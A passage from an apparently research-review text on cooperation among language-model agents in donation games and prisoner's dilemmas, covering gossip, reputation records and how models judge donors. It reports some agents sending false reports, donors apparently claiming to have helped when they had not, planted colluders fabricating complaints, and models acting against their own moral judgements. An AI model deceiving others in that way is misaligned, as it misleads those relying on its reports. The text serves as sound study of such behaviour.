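OpenAI's model cooperated more in all seven tournaments. If each company's model were equally likely to cooperate more, OpenAI's would do so in all seven one time in 128. But the tournaments involved only two pairs of models, each ran once, and the gap was about three points in three of them. Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, where it cooperated as often as GPT-4o mini.

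In the most revealing tournament, each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. With these payoffs, the threat of future defection can make cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, and here it was one quarter. Gemini almost always defected and grew from two agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. GPT-4o mini's cooperation didn't depend on whether it benefited, as one would expect of a prior disposition. Most matches ended after one round, though, so the figures mainly describe opening moves.

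The experiments with written strategies support the same conclusion. In Zúñiga Bolívar's May 2026 study, both Gemini models had at least as many aggressive outcomes as GPT-5.4 Mini in all 12 combinations of prompt style, starting mix and presence of errors. Because the results agree across several releases and two very different methods, they are unlikely to be an accident of one prompt.

The difference between Google and OpenAI models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does not extend to other games. In the 2024 Donor Game, Gemini populations did better than GPT populations, and in the group games Willis and colleagues found that Gemini's selfish strategies were more cooperative than those of the other two models. Model size may also explain part of the pattern, because the OpenAI models that cooperated readily include two small ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 Mini, while the full-sized GPT-4o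 gave little in the Donor Game. The evidence supports a difference between particular Google and OpenAI models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not a general ranking of the two companies.

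## Reputation and gossip among agents of a single generation

In the generational Donor Game, agents had a record of each other's conduct and advice inherited from earlier winners. Several experiments published in 2026 keep the reputations but remove the inherited advice, so any cooperation must come from the model, the prompt and what happens within one game.

### When helping can be an equilibrium

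Zhu and colleagues first worked out when self-interested players could keep helping each other in a donation game where no two players meet twice. They looked for equilibria in which no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now.

Let V be what a donor expects to earn from all later rounds. Helping gives the donor −c + γV, and refusing gives it γV. If V is the same in both cases, refusing is better by c, so helping can be better only if the donor's choice changes V.

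When everyone knows which round is last, donors refuse in that round and so, by backward induction, in every earlier one, which means a donor's choice never changes V. Public records make no difference, because nobody will act on them. Donors also refuse in an endless game without records, since only the recipient sees what the donor did and the two never meet again.

With public records and no known end, V can depend on the donor's choice. Suppose all players help until somebody refuses, after which nobody ever helps again. A player who alternates between donor and recipient and always helps then earns

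−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A player who refuses earns 0 in this round and every later one. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if the discount factor γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 when b = 5 and c = 1. With these values, helping is worth about −0.5 at γ = 0.1, 2 at γ = 0.5 and 198 at γ = 0.99.

Gossip can take the place of public records. If every recipient truthfully announces what its donor did, later donors can act on the announcements, and the condition on γ stays the same. In this equilibrium a recipient's earnings don't depend on what it announces, so it has no selfish reason to tell the truth or to lie. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium too, because a player surrounded by refusers only loses by helping, so the theory shows when cooperation is possible but doesn't predict that agents will cooperate.

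Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation was not an equilibrium in the generational Donor Game, but their result for finite games doesn't apply directly, because the agents did not know the number of rounds. Backward induction would still lead the agents to refuse to donate in every round if they were all certain that the game would end by, say, round 50, and knew that the others were certain too. But the prompt gave them no such limit.

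Their other criticisms are better founded. The experimenters supplied an accurate record of past donations, which agents in the real world might not have. The results also seemed to depend on a favourable start, and the experiment covered only three models.

### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether language models would reach the cooperative equilibrium. Nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds, just enough for every pair to meet once, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each round had one donor and one recipient, and each agent was the donor four times. The researchers prompted the agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main version, they also told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99.

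In the gossip condition, which Zhu and colleagues call ALIGN, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a public message about the donor. All agents could read every earlier message. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

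| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

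Cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the "Gossip" column. All eight models helped more in that condition than without gossip, and the four reasoning models never helped without gossip. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory recommends in all four conditions.

Gossip made GPT-4o Mini help more, whether or not a good reputation could benefit it. Its rate of helping rose from 36 to 99 per cent with gossip, and it kept helping even when the last round was known and when future payoffs were worth almost nothing. A prior disposition to help, strengthened by talk of reputation, would explain this better than a calculation of benefits.

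Results for several other models depended heavily on the prompt's details. The main version included hints about how to look for an equilibrium. Without the hints, helping rose from 60 to 91 per cent for Gemini but fell from 94 to 58 for Llama and from 73 to 46 for Kimi. When agents kept no memory of their earlier reflections, Kimi and Qwen never helped, while Gemini and Llama helped at least 98 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek versions helped at least 94 per cent of the time in all three versions of the prompt.

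Results for Gemini and Qwen also varied widely between runs. Their standard errors, 22 and 24 points, are close to the largest possible with five runs, so nearly all agents must have helped in some runs and hardly any in others. Claude populations in the generational game split similarly. A population's early history can evidently determine the outcome even when nothing passes between generations.

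Gossip also mattered in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their goods and buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. With o4-mini, sellers offered high quality about 82 per cent of the time even without reviews, and reviews hardly changed that.

### Free riders, false reports and bare signals

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as they had more encounters with it and complaints spread. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and made up complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two colluders.

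Some gossip was false even when nobody had planted a liar. One Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating just after the donor had refused. A Qwen agent condemned a donor who had helped, and it advised others to withhold help from that donor.

False reports did more damage when donors could also describe their own actions. DeepSeek Reasoner still helped every time and o4-mini 94 per cent of the time, and both nearly always reported truthfully. But helping fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama, from 73 to 22 for Kimi and from 69 to 0 for Qwen. Llama's donors reported honestly in 15 per cent of rounds and helped in the same share, which would be the case if they always claimed to have helped. Average helping across the eight models fell from 86 to 58 per cent, but Zhu and colleagues present the test as evidence that gossip is robust, because most models kept cooperating.

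A further test replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When the digits had no agreed meaning, donors helped 43 per cent of the time on average. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, they helped 77 per cent of the time, not far below the 86 per cent with full messages. The increase was largest for o4-mini, from 20 to 99 per cent. Without the explanation, one o4-mini donor had refused to help because signals nobody interprets "cannot enforce reciprocity".

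Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace gossip in ordinary language. Four models helped less when they received digits with an explained meaning than when they received messages, but none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error. The evidence that signals need a shared meaning is much stronger.

Words such as "generous" and "exploit" already have a shared meaning for agents running on the same model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the cooperation may depend partly on assumptions about reputation and punishment that models learned in training. If so, the agents started the game with an assessment norm and did not have to develop one.

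### Reputation compared with repetition and contracts

Reputation did much worse in a larger comparison. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against other arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

In the reputation conditions, players met a random partner each round and knew there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. They could see what had happened in the partner's last three rounds. In an extended version, they could also see the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners, which gave them second-order and higher-order information.

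The alternatives worked as follows:

- Under repetition, the same players met again and again.
- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, according to a plan they knew in advance.
- Under contracts, players could agree to pay each other for particular actions.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

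| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Basic reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Extended reputation | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Theory gave a reason to expect the extended version to do better than the basic one. With unlimited records of this kind, players can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can then be an equilibrium in which every threat of punishment is credible. For the basic version, and for records that go back only a few rounds, they proved a weaker result, which allows equilibria that rely on threats players might not want to carry out.

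The extra, higher-order information did not help. The extended version scored lower in all four games, but the gap was large only in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of record length and continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. Averaged over these, each version achieved 44 per cent of the possible gain. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the extra information does harm.

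The models reliably punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. However, players lacked a record only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation after that round could produce the same pattern. Comparing partners with different records within the same round would show whether the models failed to reward cooperation or simply cooperated less as the game went on.

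Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their decisions. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other arrangement. Models occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition, but not under reputation.

They then simulated a population in which users switch to models that earn more. Selection raised the score from 59 to 99 per cent with repetition and lowered it from 7 to 2 per cent without any arrangement. Their method relies on results from fixed groups of players, so it could not handle the reputation condition, in which partners kept changing. The comparison therefore omits the combination of reputation and selection, which Vallinder and Hughes studied.

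### Why gossip did better than bare histories

A good reputation was worth much more in the gossip experiment than in the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used. In the gossip experiment, a player who refused to help stood to lose about 200 times what it saved, if others never helped it again. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 2. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a permanently punished defector would lose only about four times what it gained.

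Higher stakes don't explain the whole difference. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5, an agent that refused to help lost three times as much through its damaged reputation as it saved by refusing, a slightly lower ratio than in the prisoner's dilemma. The eight models still helped 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with cooperation rates of 41 and 36 per cent in that game. But the two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough.

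The mix of models in each population may also matter. In the gossip experiment, all agents ran on the same model and so probably interpreted messages in the same way, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models. One of these, GPT-4o, sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable, even after working out which action was best, and a few players like this can make many records unreliable.

The form of the information is a more likely reason. Agents in the gossip experiment read judgements in plain language, and the prompt called their options "cooperate" and "defect". Tewolde and colleagues used neutral labels such as "A0" and "A1" so that models would not recognize familiar games, and players had to decide what a list of past moves meant. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation may have worked poorly partly because agents had no way to agree on a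 norm for interpreting these histories. The experiment with digits supports this, since explaining the digits raised helping from 43 to 77 per cent with the same models and payoffs. No experiment has yet added gossip or an explicit norm to the CoopEval games.

A shared way of reading the record could also explain why a longer trace helped Claude in the generational Donor Game, while extra history did not help in CoopEval. Newcomers to the Donor Game inherited written rules for how much weight to give each donation in the trace, while CoopEval players inherited no rules. But the longer trace may have helped Claude just by showing how generous the population was. The results for trace length also come from only a few runs with older models, so the conflict between the two experiments may be smaller than it looks.

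### Strangers with a score and partners of one's choice

A stranger's good reputation can affect how a model treats them even when the model gains nothing by rewarding it. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. They showed each model the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history that matched it. In half the trials, they also told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half they promised it anonymity.

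Three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. The difference was 37 points for two instruction-tuned models, which were not fine-tuned to reason at length. Telling a model that its choice would be public raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning group and 4 points in the instruction-tuned group.

Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the stranger's score, so a self-interested player should always defect when its choice is anonymous. Both groups still tended to cooperate more with strangers who had better scores. They had no population to learn this from, so the tendency must have come from training or the prompt. With only five models, though, the difference between the groups could be due to other differences between the models rather than to reasoning.

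Reputation also works differently when agents can choose their partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built RepuNet, a system for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini (*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*). The agents wrote evaluations of those they met, gossiped about them, and decided whom to stay in contact with. Some initially preferred the common good and others their own gain. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, in per cent.

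| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Removing gossip hardly mattered in this experiment because agents could meet the same partners again and judge them from experience. The experiment is therefore partly a test of direct reciprocity and partner choice. Gossip was essential in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because agents never met the same partner twice.

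GPT-4o Mini's willingness to cooperate also varies widely with the setting. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated only 9 per cent of the time without reputations or gossip. A version of the gossip experiment where both players chose at once had the same basic structure, but there the model cooperated 91 per cent of the time without gossip. The payoffs, prompts and chances of meeting again differed between the two games, so no single rate describes how cooperative the model is.

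### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

According to one view, models that reason more cooperate less. Tewolde cites two 2025 studies that support it. Li and Shirado found that models optimized for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games.

Jung and colleagues found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff for the current round alone. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting is always better by this calculation, which is correct for one round but ignores the effect on later rounds.

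Zhu and colleagues argue instead that reasoning models are more responsive to incentives. Their strongest reasoning models helped only when doing so could benefit them. In CoopEval, too, the most common reasons models gave for cooperating were self-interest and equilibrium play.

Qwen3-8B's short-sighted calculation was also easy to change. Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding it that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and with exploitative partners then grew from 53 to 80 points, although the payoffs were the same. The model could evidently take later rounds into account, but often didn't unprompted.

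The evidence suggests that reasoning models are more responsive to incentives rather than less cooperative in general, but reasoning itself may not be the main cause. The best test is to run the same model with and without reasoning, as two of the experiments did. DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped without gossip in either mode, and with gossip it helped 94 per cent of the time in chat mode and 100 per cent in reasoning mode. The gap was wider when both players chose at once (68 per cent in chat mode and 100 in reasoning mode) and when the discount factor was 0.1, so that helping could not benefit the helper (27 per cent and 0). With Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning made little difference to scores under repetition (63 per cent with it and 65 without) or basic reputation (28 and 20).

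Comparisons between groups of models are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues class Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a reasoning model, while Tewolde and colleagues class a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as a non-reasoning one. The chat models in the gossip experiment wrote a short justification for each choice, so they also did some reasoning.

A model's age may matter more than whether it uses reasoning. In CoopEval's single-round games, recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning, and only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that don't reason at length when used. GPT-4o Mini, also from 2024, kept helping in the gossip experiment when helping wasn't in its interest. Llama 4 Maverick is an exception to the age pattern, since it was released in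 2025 but helped in 54 per cent of decisions even when the last round was known.

Both experiments also told the agents to maximize their own payoff, so agents that refused to cooperate when that raised their payoff may have been following instructions. The results don't show how generous the same models would be without that goal. They suggest that when a newer model has that goal, its cooperation with strangers will depend on whether others find out how it behaves and can interpret what they learn.

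## How language models judge those who help and those who refuse

The gossip experiments suggest that reputation supports cooperation among language models when the agents interpret a record the same way. How an agent plays doesn't reliably show how it interprets a record, because its choices also depend on its goal and on what it expects from others. Pires and colleagues therefore asked 21 models, without a game, to judge people who had helped someone or refused to.

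In each of the 43,200 scenarios, the model reads that it knows two people and that it last judged one of them, the recipient, to be good or bad. The other, the donor, then helps or refuses to help the recipient, and the model must call the donor "good" or "bad". Each of the four combinations of the donor's act and the recipient's reputation has 10,800 scenarios, made from five wordings, nine contexts and 240 ordered pairs of names. The contexts range from none to a recipient who needs money to eat, and the 16 names suggest men and women from four parts of the world.

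### From verdicts to a norm

A model's assessment norm consists of four probabilities, each the share of good verdicts in a set of 10,800 scenarios. GPT-4o judged donors good in 100 per cent of scenarios where they helped a good recipient and in 19.7 per cent where they refused to. For bad recipients, the figures were 99.7 per cent for helping and 68.5 per cent for refusing. In a simulated population that follows GPT-4o's judgement, a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a good reputation with probability 0.685. If observers misremember one verdict in a hundred, the probability becomes 0.99 × 0.685 + 0.01 × 0.315, or about 0.68.

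The four standard norms from theory are special cases in which every probability is 0 or 1, and the two probabilities for bad recipients are enough to distinguish them. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the norms using the same two probabilities.

Pires and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the probability of 0.685 reflects variation across scenarios, not indecision about each case. GPT-4o approved of the refusal in some wordings and contexts and disapproved of it in others.

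### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

Nineteen of the 21 models approved of helping a good recipient almost every time. Twenty approved of refusing to help a good recipient in at most a quarter of scenarios. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which called nearly everyone good. The table gives the percentage of good verdicts in the other cases for 11 of the models.

| Model | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
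|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 100.0 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Grok 2 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 100.0 | 83.5 |

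Fifteen models approved more than 95 per cent of the time when someone helped a bad recipient. They differed over refusing to help one. Image scoring condemns that refusal and simple standing accepts it, and most of the fifteen fell somewhere between the two. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, since it usually condemned people who helped bad recipients. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards shunning.

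In most model families, the newer or larger version was closer to simple standing. Pires and colleagues interpret this as a shift to more complex norms that take the recipient's reputation into account, but part of the shift may be greater leniency towards people who refuse. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, approval of refusing a bad recipient rose by 37 points, and approval of refusing a good one rose by 17. The two Claude models show the same pattern. DeepSeek R1 fits the interpretation better, because it was more tolerant than DeepSeek V3 of refusing bad recipients and less tolerant of refusing good ones.

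People also find it hard to judge someone who refuses a bad recipient. In the experiment reported in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, helping always raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. The models had no neutral option, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to answer, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the scenario didn't state the costs. Pires and colleagues excluded these replies from the averages, so the percentages for these two models describe only the cases they judged.

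The verdicts also depended on irrelevant details. Changing the gender or region that a name suggests moved the share of good verdicts by up to almost ten percentage points, averaged over all models. Models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Context had a larger effect. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40 per cent lower when the scenario named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when someone merely asked for help. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave the most consistent verdicts, while the verdicts of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B depended heavily on names, phrasing and context.

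### What the norms would do in a population

To find out how much cooperation each norm would support, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who play the donation game, consult one language model about everything they see, and adopt its verdicts. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. Reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. People then tend to copy those who earn more, by the rule Willis and colleagues used for their simulated users, and occasionally switch at random. Pires and colleagues measured cooperation as the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps.

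When b is five times c and reputations are public, cooperation ranges from about 0.24 under shunning to 0.96 under stern judging. Most of the models' norms fall between the levels for image scoring (0.51) and simple standing (0.75), and only Llama 3.3 70B's comes near the top of the range. These levels assume that people are always judged good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. GPT-4o's norm looks close to simple standing but produced little cooperation. Pires and colleagues attribute this to the model occasionally approving of people who refuse to help good recipients.

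The stability condition from Glynatsi and colleagues suggests another reason. In a population that helps the good and refuses the bad, an act of helping leaves the helper better off if it raises the chance of a good reputation by more than c/b, which is 0.2 here. GPT-4o's norm raises that chance by 0.997 − 0.685 = 0.312 when the recipient is bad. Helpers therefore gain by helping bad recipients too, so unconditional helpers spread, and defectors can then spread as well. To prevent this, a norm that always approves of helping would have to approve of refusing the bad more than 80 per cent of the time. Llama 2 7B's is the only such norm in the study, but under it helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by just 0.15, which is too little to leave the helper better off.

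By the same calculation, only three of the 21 norms, those of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, make it worthwhile both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. Grok 2's norm narrowly misses. This fits the otherwise odd result that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 supported high cooperation in the simulation although neither follows a recognizable norm. The difference between the two probabilities for bad recipients is what matters, and it can be right even when a model's verdicts are quite erratic.

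### When people keep their own opinions

Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private, with each person judging everyone separately. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* attributes such collapses to the way disagreements about reputations multiply.

Under stern judging, disagreements about reputation spread quickly. Suppose everyone helps only those they consider good, and each person independently considers 90 per cent of the others good. A donor and an observer then disagree about a recipient 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. Whenever they disagree, the observer judges the donor bad, because the donor has either helped someone the observer thinks bad or refused someone the observer thinks good. After one round of judgements, each person considers only 82 per cent of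 the others good. Disagreement rises to 30 per cent, and the share considered good falls to 70, then 58, then 51 per cent, and settles at half. By then a defector is as likely as anyone else to have a good reputation, so helping no longer improves a donor's reputation.

Image scoring avoids this because the judgement depends only on the act, which everyone sees. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation whether reputations were public or private. But *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) calculates that under image scoring, as under stern judging, noisy private judgements leave everyone with an even chance of being considered good. That calculation leaves out unconditional helpers. Their reputations don't suffer when they misjudge a recipient, which is probably why some cooperation survives in Pires and colleagues'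 simulation.

Gossip moves a population from private towards public reputations. In the simulation, randomly chosen people adopt someone else's opinions. After people have done this once on average, disagreements are 37 per cent as common as before, and after three times on average, they are 5 per cent as common.

A population in which everyone consults the same model would not automatically have public reputations. In the scenarios, each question includes the asker's own opinion of the recipient, so two people who disagree about the recipient can get opposite verdicts on the donor. Agreement would require a central service that stores and broadcasts reputations, like the institutions that *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes in human communities.

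People may not accept a language model's verdicts. In experiments described in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague. They accepted an AI manager's verdict about as readily as a human manager's. When an AI manager and a human manager disagreed, participants favoured the AI only if it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. If people accepted a model's lenient verdicts more readily than its harsh ones, they would end up with a different norm from the model's.

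### Steering the verdicts

Pires and colleagues also repeated the scenarios with four models, adding one of four instructions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of good verdicts for helping a bad recipient, followed by the percentage for refusing one.

| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 70 | 100 / 53 | 61 / 1 | 100 / 21 |
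| Consider what you would have done as the donor | 61 / 68 | 100 / 84 | 31 / 0 | 100 / 14 |
| The goal is to maximize cooperation | 87 / 44 | 100 / 48 | 83 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
| Consider whether the verdict rewards cooperation and discourages refusal | 64 / 30 | 100 / 37 | 32 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
| Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way | 47 / 43 | 100 / 47 | 1 / 0 | 100 / 15 |

The instruction to maximize cooperation moved all four models towards image scoring. This shift would be an improvement if reputations were private, but with public reputations it is the wrong direction for a model like Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its norm originally gave donors no reason to help bad recipients. Under the instruction, helping a bad recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 0.43, well above the 0.2 needed for helping to benefit the donor. The models apparently applied the instruction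 by approving of every cooperative act, without accounting for how unconditional helping affects a population over time.

When instructed to consider whether their verdict rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal, all four models became less willing to approve of people who refused to help bad recipients, although Llama 3.1 8B had hardly ever approved of them anyway. The effects of the other two instructions depended on the model. The instruction to imagine being the donor made Phi-4 much more lenient towards people who refused to help bad recipients, and made Llama 3.1 8B harsher towards people who helped. When instructed to imagine everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned almost everybody, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85 to 2 per cent. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgments hardly changed under any of the instructions.

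### Verdicts in groups of three

Wei and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. In their scenarios, three people can each contribute to a shared pot, and the model approves or disapproves of one person's choice after being told all three reputations. The prompts labeled the choices X and Y because the words "cooperate" and "defect" could have hinted at the answer.

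By default, both models nearly always approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, much as image scoring does. Wei and colleagues then added background knowledge to the prompt, either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or a statement that the rules should sustain cooperation and deter free riding. Both additions made the models approve of refusing more often, mainly when both of the other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved of a good player's refusal only in a minority of cases.

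In theory, the case with one bad co-player matters most because it is far more common than the case with two. If 2 per cent of a population are bad, a player meets exactly one bad co-player in about 4 per cent of games and two in only 0.04 per cent. Under a norm that permits refusal only when both co-players are bad, a new free rider would therefore almost never be punished. But withholding a contribution when only one co-player is bad also hurts the good one, which may be why the models hesitated.

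These results do not show that newer models have returned to image scoring after the shift towards simple standing, because the game, the wording and the number of players all differ from those in Pires and colleagues' scenarios. Wei and colleagues asked each question 50 times at a temperature of zero, which measures how stable an answer is but not how much it depends on the wording. The summary of the leading eight also included an explicit statement that refusing a bad recipient can be an approved sanction, so some of the change may just be the models complying with that statement.

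GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the newest models known to have been asked to judge donors. Chen tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, but had them divide points between other agents instead.

### Do models act on their verdicts?

Models evidently have norms for judging others before any interaction. Whether they would also follow those norms as players matters for cooperation. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) examined 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging, across several kinds of social dilemma. In every combination that was both highly stable and highly cooperative, the judging rule approved of exactly those who act as the acting rule prescribes. Agents that refuse to help bad recipients but praise anyone who does help them would not meet this condition.

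GPT-4o is the only model that both judged donors in the study by Pires and colleagues and played the generational Donor Game. It approved of helping in nearly every scenario, yet its agents in the game gave little, and gave less over the generations. These results are compatible because GPT-4o gave up no resources by judging donors, whereas its agents in the game were instructed to maximize their own.

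A model's choices can change a great deal when giving leaves it with less. When Chen's agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider and could keep none, a group label alone typically led them to give their own member about six points more than the outsider. When they could keep some, the difference fell to about two.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares models' judgements with their actions more directly. Small open models faced each dilemma twice, once as an observer and once as the person who must act. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save three jobs by falsifying a waiting time. OLMo-3 7B chose the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its own judgement. Tulu 3, which a different developer trained further from the same base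 model, showed no such gap, and neither did Qwen 2.5 7B. How well a model's judgements predict its actions may therefore depend on its later training.

The gap between the models' judgements and their actions partly reflects how the study posed its questions. Models could reason before judging but had to choose an action by answering with a single letter. When OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 reasoned about the stakes before choosing, their actions moved closer to their judgements. The dilemmas also concern honesty, rules and loyalty more than helping strangers.

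*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found much closer agreement. It asked six models whether it is right to report a crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models' own decisions matched their view of what is right more closely than their predictions of what people do. But a model also gives up nothing by saying it would report a friend, so this result shows that two kinds of statement are consistent and doesn't test how models act when they have something to lose.

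The cooperation levels from the simulation do not predict how much language-model agents would cooperate either. The simulated players choose among three fixed strategies and copy whoever earns more, and the language model only supplies the verdicts. A direct test would have one model judge every donation in a Donor Game and show the agents only its verdicts. Varying the judge and the players separately would show how much cooperation depends on the judge's norm and how much on the players' own willingness to give.

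## Learned norms or dispositions from training

A language model can judge donors before it has played a single round, so part of what its agents do in a Donor Game may also come from training. Cooperative play has four possible sources:

- Recall: the training data include textbooks, papers and online discussions about games like this one, and a model may repeat the play they recommend.
- Helpfulness: developers fine-tune models to be helpful and considerate, and the habit may carry over into games.
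- Reasoning: a model may work out from the stated rules that cooperation pays.
- Experience: an agent may respond to what others have done, or follow advice it has inherited.

Recall and helpfulness are prior dispositions, while a learned norm requires experience. Reasoning is neither, because the same model can reach a different answer when the rules change. The table shows what each of these four explanations predicts when an experimenter changes the game. Feedback here means the payoffs and what agents find out about past play.

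| Source | Disguise the game | Alter the feedback | Change the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Play changes if the model no longer recognises the game | Little change while the game looks familiar | Play changes only if the recalled strategy says so, as tit for tat does |
| Helpfulness | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reasoning | No change if the payoffs are still clear | Play changes when the payoffs do | Play changes when a different response would earn more |
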